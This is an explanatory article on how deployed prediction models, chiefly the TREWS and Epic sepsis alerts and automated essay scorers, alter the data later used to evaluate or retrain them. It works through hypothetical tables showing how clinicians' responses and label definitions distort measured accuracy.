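# Feedback loops in hospital alerts and automated essay grading: how a deployed algorithm changes the data it later learns from

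## How a deployed model comes to learn from its own effects

A predictive model is a program that uses known facts to estimate an unknown answer, such as the chance that a patient will go into septic shock or the mark that a trained rater would give an essay. Developers build it from past cases in which both the facts and the answer are recorded. Once people act on the model's estimates, their actions affect the data from new cases. A feedback loop occurs when someone uses those data to evaluate or retrain the model or a successor. The results then partly reflect the model's own influence.

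Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in septic shock, its gravest stage, blood pressure falls dangerously low. To build an alert for it, a developer collects the records of past patients. Each record holds inputs (heart rate, temperature, laboratory results) and a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict: "developed septic shock" or "did not". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. The hospital then deploys the model by connecting it to live records, so that clinicians see an alert when a patient's score passes a threshold. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes what may follow. The model forecasts low blood pressure within six hours, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone (a steroid) at once, and the pressure holds.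 The patient's record now combines inputs like those of someone heading for shock with the label "did not". Some years later the developer retrains the model, fitting it again on data that include the period when it was in use. From records like this one, the new version learns to rate such patients as fairly safe.

An automated essay scorer is software that predicts the score a trained human rater would give an essay. It learns from essays that humans have scored, using features a computer can measure, such as length and vocabulary. Suppose that in the original training data the longer essays tended to be better, because fluent writers wrote more in the time allowed. The testing company deploys the scorer, students or their coaches notice that long essays do well, and students start padding theirs. Human raters then score a sample of the new essays, and the company retrains the scorer on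 that sample. Length is now a weaker sign of quality than it was in the original essays, partly because the old scorer led students to pad.

### Accuracy, measured on 100 patients

Imagine 100 patients on a ward, ten of whom would go into shock if they all got ordinary care, with no extra action prompted by a model. A patient's chance of shock under ordinary care is the usual-care risk. A model flags 20 patients and gives each of them a risk of 40%. It gives each of the other 80 a risk of 2.5%. The left column of figures shows what happens if nobody acts on the flags, and the right column shows what happens if clinicians treat all 20 flagged patients early and prevent four shocks.

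| | Nobody acts on the flags | Flagged patients get early treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, shock | 8 | 4 |
| Flagged, no shock | 12 | 16 |
| Not flagged, shock | 2 | 2 |
| Not flagged, no shock | 78 | 78 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 10 = 80% | 4 of 6 = 67% |
| Specificity | 78 of 90 = 87% | 78 of 94 = 83% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 90 = 13% | 16 of 94 = 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 8 of 20 = 40% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
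| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome that the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome that it leaves unflagged, and the false positive rate is the share of those patients that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This model has only two score levels, so ties occur, and each counts as half. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. It is exact in the left column, where 40% of the flagged patients and 2.5% of the others go into shock, as predicted. In the right column, the model appears to overstate flagged patients' risk by a factor of two.

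Every measure has got worse, though the model, the patients and the scores are the same and four people are better off. Even a model that is never retrained can be misjudged, because acting on its predictions changes the outcomes used to judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. If clinicians tend to treat the patients whom the model rates as high-risk, its observed positive predictive value will be too low. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2019 that the better a model and its intervention work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Balcarcel and colleagues fear that clinicians will then lose trust in a useful alert and stop using it. They also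 suggest that where staff follow the alerts closely, apparent poor performance could signal success. But a model that is really deteriorating may produce the same figures in the right-hand column, so the fall in accuracy is not evidence of benefit unless we know separately what the treatment did.

### Two possible outcomes, one record

Statisticians have a notation for what can't be seen in the right-hand column. Y(0) is whether a patient goes into shock under usual care, and Y(1) is whether the same patient does with the extra treatment, where 1 means shock and 0 means no shock. The usual-care risk is the probability that Y(0) = 1, given the patient's inputs. The hospital records Y(1) for patients who get the extra treatment and Y(0) for those who don't, so it never records both for the same patient.

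Of the 16 flagged patients who did not go into shock, 12 would have avoided it even without treatment (Y(0) = Y(1) = 0), and treatment prevented it in the other 4 (Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0). All 16 have the same entry in the database (flagged, treated, no shock), and a standard evaluation counts them all as false alarms. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two groups. An analyst can estimate the size of each group only by using information about comparable patients whose treatment did not depend on the score, such as a hold-out set of patients for whom the hospital shows no score.

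The four rescued patients are cases of a self-defeating prediction, one that prompts action that makes it less likely to come true. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, when the action it prompts makes it more likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's death, which leads the clinical team to withhold life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Self-fulfilling predictions make a bad model look accurate. This is probably more dangerous than self-defeating predictions making a good model look bad, because people are unlikely to investigate a model that seems to be right.

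Essay records have the same gap. A student who knows that software will mark her essay does not write the version she would have written for a human reader, so there is no record of it.

### Where the loop enters the data

A deployed model can change four things in the records people later use to judge or retrain it. Each comes with two invented examples, one from a hospital and one from essay scoring.

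1. The outcome changes. An alert brings early fluids and the patient never goes into shock. A low machine score sends a student to extra writing lessons, and her next essay earns a higher mark than the software predicted.
2. The inputs change. Nurses measure a flagged patient's blood pressure every hour instead of every four, so the chart looks different though the patient's body is in the same state. Students who hear that length pays write longer essays.
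3. The human-made label changes. A doctor who has seen the alert is readier to write "sepsis" in a borderline chart. A rater who sees the machine's score before marking leans towards it.
4. The choice of which cases get a label changes. Doctors order the confirming test mainly for flagged patients. A testing company sends human raters only those essays on which the software is unsure.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) divides loops slightly differently, into five types based on which part of the system a decision feeds back into. Fybish and Susnjak use the same scheme in their review of 84 works. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the outcome itself, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and makes default more likely. In a feature loop, it changes what the model can observe about a person, and in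 an individual loop, it changes the person's real characteristics. In a "model" loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training data. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In a sampling loop, the decision changes who uses the system at all. For example, when non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that mishears them, its maker collects data only from native speakers.

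The five types do not include a separate category for labels made by people. A doctor's altered diagnosis would presumably count as an outcome loop, as would a case of shock that was prevented. The difference matters to a hospital because preventing shock spares a patient harm, while altering a diagnosis changes only the chart. Feng and colleagues list a borderline case in which emergency departments may be more likely to readmit patients whom the algorithm has already marked as likely to return, so the prediction becomes part of the definition of the outcome it predicts.

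People may also respond deliberately to being scored, and Pagan and colleagues call the result an adversarial loop. Their closest example to essay scoring is college admission. Applicants who learn the admission rule can become better qualified, or they can prepare for the entrance test without becoming better qualified. The second is gaming, which means raising a score in ways that don't reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. Pagan and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Patients can game a score too. Fybish and Susnjak imagine one who knows that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms to qualify.

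These changes create a feedback loop only when somebody reuses the data. Pagan and colleagues state explicitly that an altered outcome closes the loop only if it goes back into training or validation. Because validation alone is enough, the unchanged model in the table already counts as part of a loop.

### Outside causes, and models that are simply poor

Drift is any change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and labels. A feedback loop is one of many possible causes. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish internal drift, which comes from decisions based on the model, from external drift, which would have happened without the model. Their example of external drift is an ageing population. Another would be a new records system that stores temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

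Alerts can also change without a feedback loop, as they did when Covid-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product. Three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid case, 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day; three weeks after it, 21% did. The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients, who were sicker on the whole. But the daily count of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363, and the University of Michigan paused the system after nurses complained. The virus and the response to it explain all of these changes. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the alerts had become less accurate.

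Error counts alone rarely identify the cause. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests a sepsis model, fitted to intensive-care records from 2008–2010, on records from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients in the later period, the model missed one more case among the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. On the imaginary ward, successful treatment also added four false alarms, with no change in the patients.

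Some models are poor from the start. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model at a large academic hospital, which found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. A feedback loop isn't needed to explain such weak performance. If a model ran with its scores hidden from everyone, its original inaccuracy and any external drift would remain, but the part of the error that came from people acting on current scores would disappear.

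### Where the idea comes from

Economists were the first to study this problem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. Let R(p) be the frequency that results from announcing p. If R is continuous and both quantities lie between 0 and 1, then R(p) = p for some p. On the imaginary ward, suppose that doctors respond more strongly the higher the announced risk, so that the shock rate among flagged patients is 0.4 × (1 − p). Announcing 40% then produces a rate of 24%, but announcing about 29% produces a rate of about 29%. That forecast is accurate, but it does not show that the risk under usual care is 40%.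 *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that accurate predictions can always be found efficiently, however they influence the data, but that they are often undesirable.

Medical statisticians came to this problem through diagnostic tests. Men usually have a prostate biopsy only if their level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, is above a cut-off, so doctors know little about cancer in the men below it. This is verification bias, and Feng and colleagues regard it as perhaps one of the earliest descriptions of a prediction that shapes its own data. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 people. A scan is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have the disease; it is normal in 400, of whom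 40 have a biopsy and 5 have the disease. Counting only people with biopsies, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in *Biometrics* in 1983 assumes that people without biopsies have the disease as often as those with the same scan result who had one. That gives about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, and sensitivity drops to 57%. A single patient can change the corrected figure considerably. It would be 77% if two of the 40 had the disease, and 87% if only one did.

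Software engineers gave the problem its present name. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on experience at Google to report that live systems which update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour. They distinguished direct feedback loops, in which a model affects the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems affect each other through the world, like the trading models of two rival investment firms. A hospital that runs a sepsis alert beside a separate score for general deterioration could create a hidden loop, because treatment prompted by one system changes the condition of patients the other rates. The engineers warned that both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when models are rarely updated.

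Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "performative" to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the data it is about. They let the data depend on which model is in use, instead of treating them as fixed, and worked out when repeated retraining converges. Their framework includes strategic behaviour, such as that found in test preparation, as a special case, and the changes in data that it describes are one kind of drift. Their experiment started with a real data set and used a mathematical model of how people respond to the scores.

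## Sepsis alerts that prevent the event they predict: the TREWS system

Sepsis kills an estimated 250,000 people a year in the United States and is involved in roughly one in three hospital deaths, according to epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (2026). Antibiotics treat the infection that causes sepsis, but they can't repair an organ that has already failed, so early treatment is important. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that each hour of delay can reduce survival by 8%.

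Treating sepsis early is hard because the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other conditions. Hospitals can't give antibiotics to everyone with a fever, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Alert software is meant to identify patients with sepsis sooner, but *Desired characteristics of a clinical decision support system for early sepsis recognition* (2022), an interview study with hospital clinicians, noted that such systems had not reliably improved care or patient outcomes.

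### What TREWS predicts and what a clinician sees

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and Bayesian Health sells it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, describe TREWS as estimating the usual-care risk, which is a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care with no additional intervention. In its clearance document for the commercial version, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) instead says that the device helps to detect sepsis early or to predict it within 24 hours. This difference affects the feedback loop. If early antibiotics keep a patient who already has sepsis from going into shock, the label "developed septic shock" changes from yes to no, but the label "had sepsis" stays yes.

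The commercial version uses 115 items from the electronic record, including vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and the complaint that brought the patient in. It makes a new prediction within an hour of new data arriving. When the risk is high, the clinician sees a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the patient's record, with a summary of the clinical factors that may have contributed. The items also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, so a clinician's response to one flag can become part of the input to the next prediction.

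A clinician who agrees with an alert confirms it and can order antibiotics at once. If early treatment follows, the hospital records the outcome Y(1). A clinician who disagrees dismisses the alert, and care continues much as before. The hospital then records an outcome close to Y(0), though the alert has still prompted someone to look at the patient. An alert that nobody answers stays pending.

Many sepsis tools start only when a clinician already suspects the disease. For example, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, to which the FDA compared the Bayesian Health device, produces a single score for patients whose doctor has ordered a blood culture. TREWS monitors every adult from arrival, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, so it has more opportunity to change both what happens to a patient and the data.

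### What happened in five hospitals

Roy Adams of Johns Hopkins and colleagues published a prospective study of patients' outcomes under TREWS in *Nature Medicine* in July 2022. HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals during the study, and that the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had identified before anyone started antibiotics. Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

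Patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians responded promptly, according to Medical Device Network. Among patients the system also marked as high-risk, Medical Xpress (2022) reports an adjusted difference in mortality of 4.5 percentage points. Several of the researchers disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow or absent ones and can't directly measure how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without TREWS. The fast responses were also not assigned at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises the possibility that alerts stayed pending where the care team was small or overwhelmed, in which case patients might have done worse with or without the software. Adams replied that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible,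 and that such environmental factors had little effect on how clinicians responded.

That answer weakens the objection about staffing, but researchers can adjust only for recorded differences. A patient with textbook symptoms may get a quick confirmation and also be easier to treat than one whose symptoms suggest another condition. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues write that the study showed TREWS to reduce deaths and organ failure, but this design cannot establish that. Still, earlier evidence that fast treatment saves lives makes a real benefit plausible.

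Including only patients with sepsis could also hide some of the benefit. If early antibiotics cured a patient's infection before it became sepsis, that patient would not be among the 6,877. The group with prompt responses would then be missing some survivors, and its death rate would look too high.

In a second study from 2022, Henry and colleagues examined what happened between the alert and treatment. According to Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, the study found that the alert made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to place the first order. Henry and colleagues also found that how likely clinicians were to interact with the alert depended on their previous interactions with it. They expected trust to keep changing as clinicians gained experience. A hospital could therefore run the same model for two years and get a different amount of early treatment from it each year.

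Randomisation would give a firmer answer on deaths. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals, units or teams to use a model or not, though they warn that such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is outdated by the end. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) work at the University of California San Diego, where researchers built another sepsis model, COMPOSER. Their paper, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, lists alternatives for when randomisation isn't feasible. A hospital group can introduce an alert at one site at a time and compare sites that have it with sites still waiting. Analysts can also project the earlier trend in deaths forward and compare it with what happened after the launch, or compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below, who are nearly as ill but trigger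 no alert. All of these designs test whether the alert helps patients, not whether its predictions are accurate.

The FDA cleared TREWS on 30 April 2026, having found it substantially equivalent to the ImmunoScore. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for TREWS. Neither decision provides a new estimate of lives saved. Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* reports that Cleveland Clinic, which has 23 hospitals, has invested in the company. As more hospitals turn on such alerts, fewer recent sepsis records will be free of their influence.

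### How success lowers the score

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop septic shock. Under usual care, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would develop it. Once the alert is live, 80 of the flagged patients get early treatment, which prevents half of the septic shock cases among them. Assume for now that the 20 flagged patients who don't get early treatment are just as ill as the 80 who do.

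| | Patients | Shock under usual care | Shock with the alert live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, treated early | 80 | 48 | 24 |
| Flagged, not treated early | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 80 | 56 |
| Positive predictive value | | 60 of 100 = 60% | 36 of 100 = 36% |
| Sensitivity | | 60 of 80 = 75% | 36 of 56 = 64% |

The alert has spared 24 people, and both measures of its accuracy have fallen. The size of the fall depends on two quantities. Let r be the share of flagged patients whom early treatment reaches, and e the share of cases that it prevents among them. The number of flagged patients who go into shock is then 60 × (1 − re), which gives:

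- positive predictive value = 0.6 × (1 − re)
- sensitivity = 60(1 − re) / [60(1 − re) + 20]

The table uses r = 0.8 and e = 0.5. If treatment reached every flagged patient and prevented 90% of cases, only six flagged patients would go into shock. Positive predictive value would then be 6% and sensitivity 23%, even though the alert had prevented shock in 54 people.

The finding on clinicians' experience matters because r can change while the model stays the same. If growing trust raised r from 0.4 to 0.8, positive predictive value would drop from 48% to 36%. If clinicians then tired of apparent false alarms and stopped responding, it would rise to 60%, so the model scores highest on these measures when everyone ignores it.

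Researchers have observed the first steps in this process with TREWS. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly had faster antibiotic orders and fewer deaths. The loss of measured accuracy and the effect on any later version that learns from the records are inferences from those observations. The 2022 study found that TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, but clinicians were responding to its alerts at the time. With the alerts hidden, the figure might have been higher or lower, depending on how early treatment affected who was diagnosed with sepsis.

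### Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, and the reply

When a model's accuracy falls, the usual response is to refit it. In their 2019 article *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh doubted that this is always the best response. In the example, a model refitted to the new records would give the flagged group a risk of 36% instead of 60%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 50%, the alerts for these patients stop, early treatment stops with them, and the 24 prevented cases return. After the next refit, the model again gives a risk of 60%, and the alerts resume.

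To avoid this, Lenert and colleagues wanted developers to include treatment in the model, "holistically modeling the outcome and intervention(s)", and hospitals to keep checking the models they use. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed…*, agreed about the problem and the need for checking, but argued that modelling treatment directly is not enough without an explicit causal method.

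Their objection is easiest to see if clinicians choose whom to treat by how ill each patient looks. Of the 100 flagged patients, suppose 50 look gravely ill, and 40 of them would go into shock under usual care. The other 50 look better, and 20 of them would go into shock. Clinicians treat only the gravely ill, and treatment again prevents half of the cases, so 20 of the 50 treated patients go into shock, as do 20 of the 50 untreated patients. Suppose a developer now adds "treated early" to the model's inputs, but the database doesn't record how ill the patients looked. The model will learn that flagged patients face a 40% risk with or without treatment, even though treatment halves the risk.

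Sperrin and colleagues proposed that a model used for alerts should first estimate what a patient's risk would be without intervention, which they call the treatment-naive risk. With that as a baseline, the model can then estimate the risk under each treatment a doctor might consider. (Balcarcel and colleagues use "treatment-naive" for almost the opposite, a model that does not account for how its predictions affect treatment.)

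In the first version of the example, a flagged patient's risk is 60% under usual care and 30% with early treatment. A refitted model would predict 36%, the average across the 80 patients whom treatment reached and the 20 whom it did not. That average would change if the hospital hired more nurses and treatment reached more patients. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics needs the 60% and the 30%, and can do little with the 36% because it already assumes how often patients get treated.

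Estimating these risks is much harder than making an ordinary prediction, as Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge. One difficulty is that treatment and illness affect each other over time. For example, low blood pressure prompts a doctor to give fluids, the fluids raise the pressure, and the new reading influences the next decision. Balcarcel and colleagues say that the ideal data come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the analyst must assume that the database contains every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't. That assumption is false in the example with the gravely ill patients. Even a perfect record of how ill they looked would not be enough, because clinicians treated all 50, leaving no similar untreated patients for comparison.

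As Feng, Gossmann and colleagues describe it, TREWS already aims to predict the quantity that Sperrin and colleagues asked for. This makes its predictions easier to interpret but no easier to check, because the hospital still has no record of Y(0), the outcome without early treatment, for the patients it treats early.

### Judging the model on untreated patients only

An obvious fix is to exclude the treated patients. The alert did not lead to early treatment for the remaining patients, so their outcomes seem to be what the model was predicting. In the first version of the example, this leaves 20 flagged patients, 12 of whom go into shock, and the 900 unflagged patients, 20 of whom do. In the second version, where clinicians treat only the gravely ill, it leaves 50 flagged patients, 20 of whom go into shock.

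| | Everyone, under usual care | Untreated only, if treatment misses flagged patients at random | Untreated only, if clinicians treat the gravely ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Flagged, shock | 60 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged, shock | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 38% | 50% |

The middle column shows the favourable case, in which chance alone decides which flagged patients go untreated. Positive predictive value is still correct. Sensitivity falls by half, because excluding the treated patients removes 48 of the 60 flagged cases but none of the 20 the model missed. The AUC also falls, from 0.85 to 0.68. Untreated patients are mostly people the model rated as low-risk, so any measure that depends on the mix of high and low scores will be wrong for the whole hospital.

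An analyst could correct the mix by counting each untreated flagged patient five times, since one in five went untreated, which restores the 60 cases and the sensitivity of 75%. But the analyst has to know the untreated share, and Feng, Gossmann and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate such shares reliably while clinicians' trust in an alert is changing. The method also becomes unreliable when the alert works well. If clinicians treated 99 of the 100 flagged patients, the analyst would have to count the remaining patient 100 times.

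In the right-hand column, the untreated flagged patients are the ones who looked better. Only 40% of them go into shock, so the model's prediction of 60% seems too high, although it is exactly right for the flagged group as a whole. Counting each untreated patient twice would still give 40%. If the patients who go without early treatment are mainly those on overstretched wards, or those too frail for aggressive care, the untreated group may instead be sicker than the rest, and a model that overstates risk could pass the test.

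The alert can also affect these patients' outcomes. A nurse who sees a flag may check the patient more often, even if the doctor dismisses it, and may catch a later decline sooner than usual care would have.

The comparison gets worse as clinicians come to trust the alert. Suppose they once treated only the 50 gravely ill patients but now also treat the 30 most worrying of the others. Of the 20 flagged patients who remain untreated, perhaps four go into shock. Positive predictive value in the untreated group drops from 40% to 20%, and a hospital watching that figure would conclude that the model was failing, when only the clinicians' behaviour had changed. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues warn of such false alarms about a model's performance, though they show that untreated patients can be informative if the records capture what drives treatment or if the bias in who goes untreated stays constant.

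## Sepsis scores that read clinicians' own actions: the Epic Sepsis Model

Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection. A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as an input can therefore give a high score to a patient whom staff are already treating. If an earlier alert prompted the order, the model's output has also influenced its input.

The Epic Sepsis Model has been the main test case for this problem. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the first version in 2018 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the total into a risk. It gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and Epic suggested that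 hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory values and nurses' assessments, but also procedures and the medicines that staff have given (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 for live predictions. More than 100 organisations still used version 1.

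A hospital can fit version 2 to its own records before switching it on. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, did so with about 250,000 patient visits from the first five months of 2023. Local fitting adapts the model to local patients, but it may also carry a feedback loop from one version to the next. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied all used version 1 alerts until they switched to version 2, and each fitted version 2 to its past patients. If those patients came from the years when version 1 was in use, version 2 learned partly from orders that version 1 had prompted. Wong and colleagues did not examine how much difference this made.

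### From alert to order to label

A feverish patient's version 1 score might reach 7, triggering an alert. A doctor who had been inclined to wait then orders a blood culture, antibiotics and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so once those orders enter the record, the next score can rise even if the patient is no worse.

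The orders can also help determine the label. Epic trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition. When hospitals apply this definition to their records, they count a patient as having sepsis if staff ordered a body-fluid culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ dysfunction score rose by at least two points. Only the organ score describes the patient's body, so someone with the same organ dysfunction whose doctor never ordered a culture can't get the label.

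This affects measured accuracy in the opposite direction from TREWS, where successful treatment removed positive labels from flagged patients. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the model flags 100. Forty of the flagged patients and 60 of the others have enough organ dysfunction for a sepsis label, but they get it only if staff also order cultures and antibiotics.

| | Staff order as they would without alerts | Alerts prompt extra orders | Alerts shift orders towards flagged patients |
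|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled as sepsis | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Not flagged, labelled as sepsis | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 20 of 40 = 50% | 30 of 50 = 60% | 30 of 40 = 75% |
| Share of all patients labelled | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The patients are equally ill in all three columns. In the middle column, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for ten flagged patients whom they would otherwise have only monitored. In the last column, doctors also become less likely to suspect sepsis in unflagged patients, and ten of those patients miss treatment they would otherwise have received. The model looks best in the last column because its predictions influence the treatment decisions that determine the label.

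### Evidence for each link

There is some experimental evidence that sepsis alerts influence clinicians' orders. Wong and colleagues cite a 2022 randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues in *Critical Care Medicine*, in which showing a sepsis warning to emergency doctors and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics. But Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Burgin and colleagues found no improvement in the time to antibiotics among septic patients when a hospital used Epic's model. The effect may depend on who sees the warning and what the hospital expects them to do.

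Counts of orders alone can't show whether an alert changed what clinicians did. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* covers 659 children who had a sepsis alert on admission. Staff took blood cultures from 80% of them but formally managed only 8% as having sepsis. We don't know how many of those cultures the alert prompted without a comparison group of similar children whose alerts were hidden from staff.

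The later links are inferences. An antibiotic order can raise a version 1 score because antibiotics are in the formula, but the evaluations of the model do not measure how many high scores resulted from orders prompted by an alert. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) mention the whole sequence as a possible flaw in their study of version 1 in Houston, where the alert was live throughout. They write that the alert may have encouraged cultures and antibiotics, and that those orders may have changed the scores and the timing of alerts, but they did not measure either effect.

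Wong and colleagues have a similar worry about the labels in their study of version 2, but give two reasons for thinking the effect is small. The rate of sepsis after the switch matched historical rates, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. Comparing the rates would detect the change in the middle column of the table but miss the one in the last column, where the overall rate stays at 4%. The second reason also weakens the first, because the historical rates come from a period with alerts too. The comparison can therefore show what happened when one alert replaced another, but not what happened when alerts were first introduced.

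Alerts may also change diagnosis codes, which could make a model appear to save lives. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues' criticism of version 1 by saying that other organisations had published on the model's benefits for patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study with better outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital once an alert was in use. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness may have brought milder cases into the count. For example, 20 of 100 septic patients might die before an alert is introduced. If staff then also record 60 milder cases as sepsis, and two of those patients die, mortality falls from 20% to 14% even though no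 additional lives were saved.

### Accuracy before clinicians act

Researchers at the University of Michigan ran the outside test that found an AUC of 0.63 for version 1. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the test covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The researchers called the AUC "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap probably came from a difference in how sepsis was labeled. Michigan used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, whereas Epic's definition depended on treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers describes Epic's definition as based on billing codes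 alone. A model that has treatments among its inputs will more easily match a label that also reflects treatment.

Kamran and colleagues then tested how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores calculated after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They ran the analysis for three periods, using each stay's highest score within the period.

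| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row has little practical meaning, because it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. The performance in the bottom row is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of the listed orders before the criteria were met, so clinicians usually suspected the disease before the computer could confirm it. Blood cultures mattered most. With scores from before the culture order, the AUC was 0.53. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a news release in which Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggested that some of the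 model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Earlier scores also use less information. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop therefore also occurred in a model that could not use orders, and the remaining 0.06 better indicates how much Epic's model relied on them. The method may also have lowered the 0.47 slightly, because half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours and may have had longer to reach a high maximum score.

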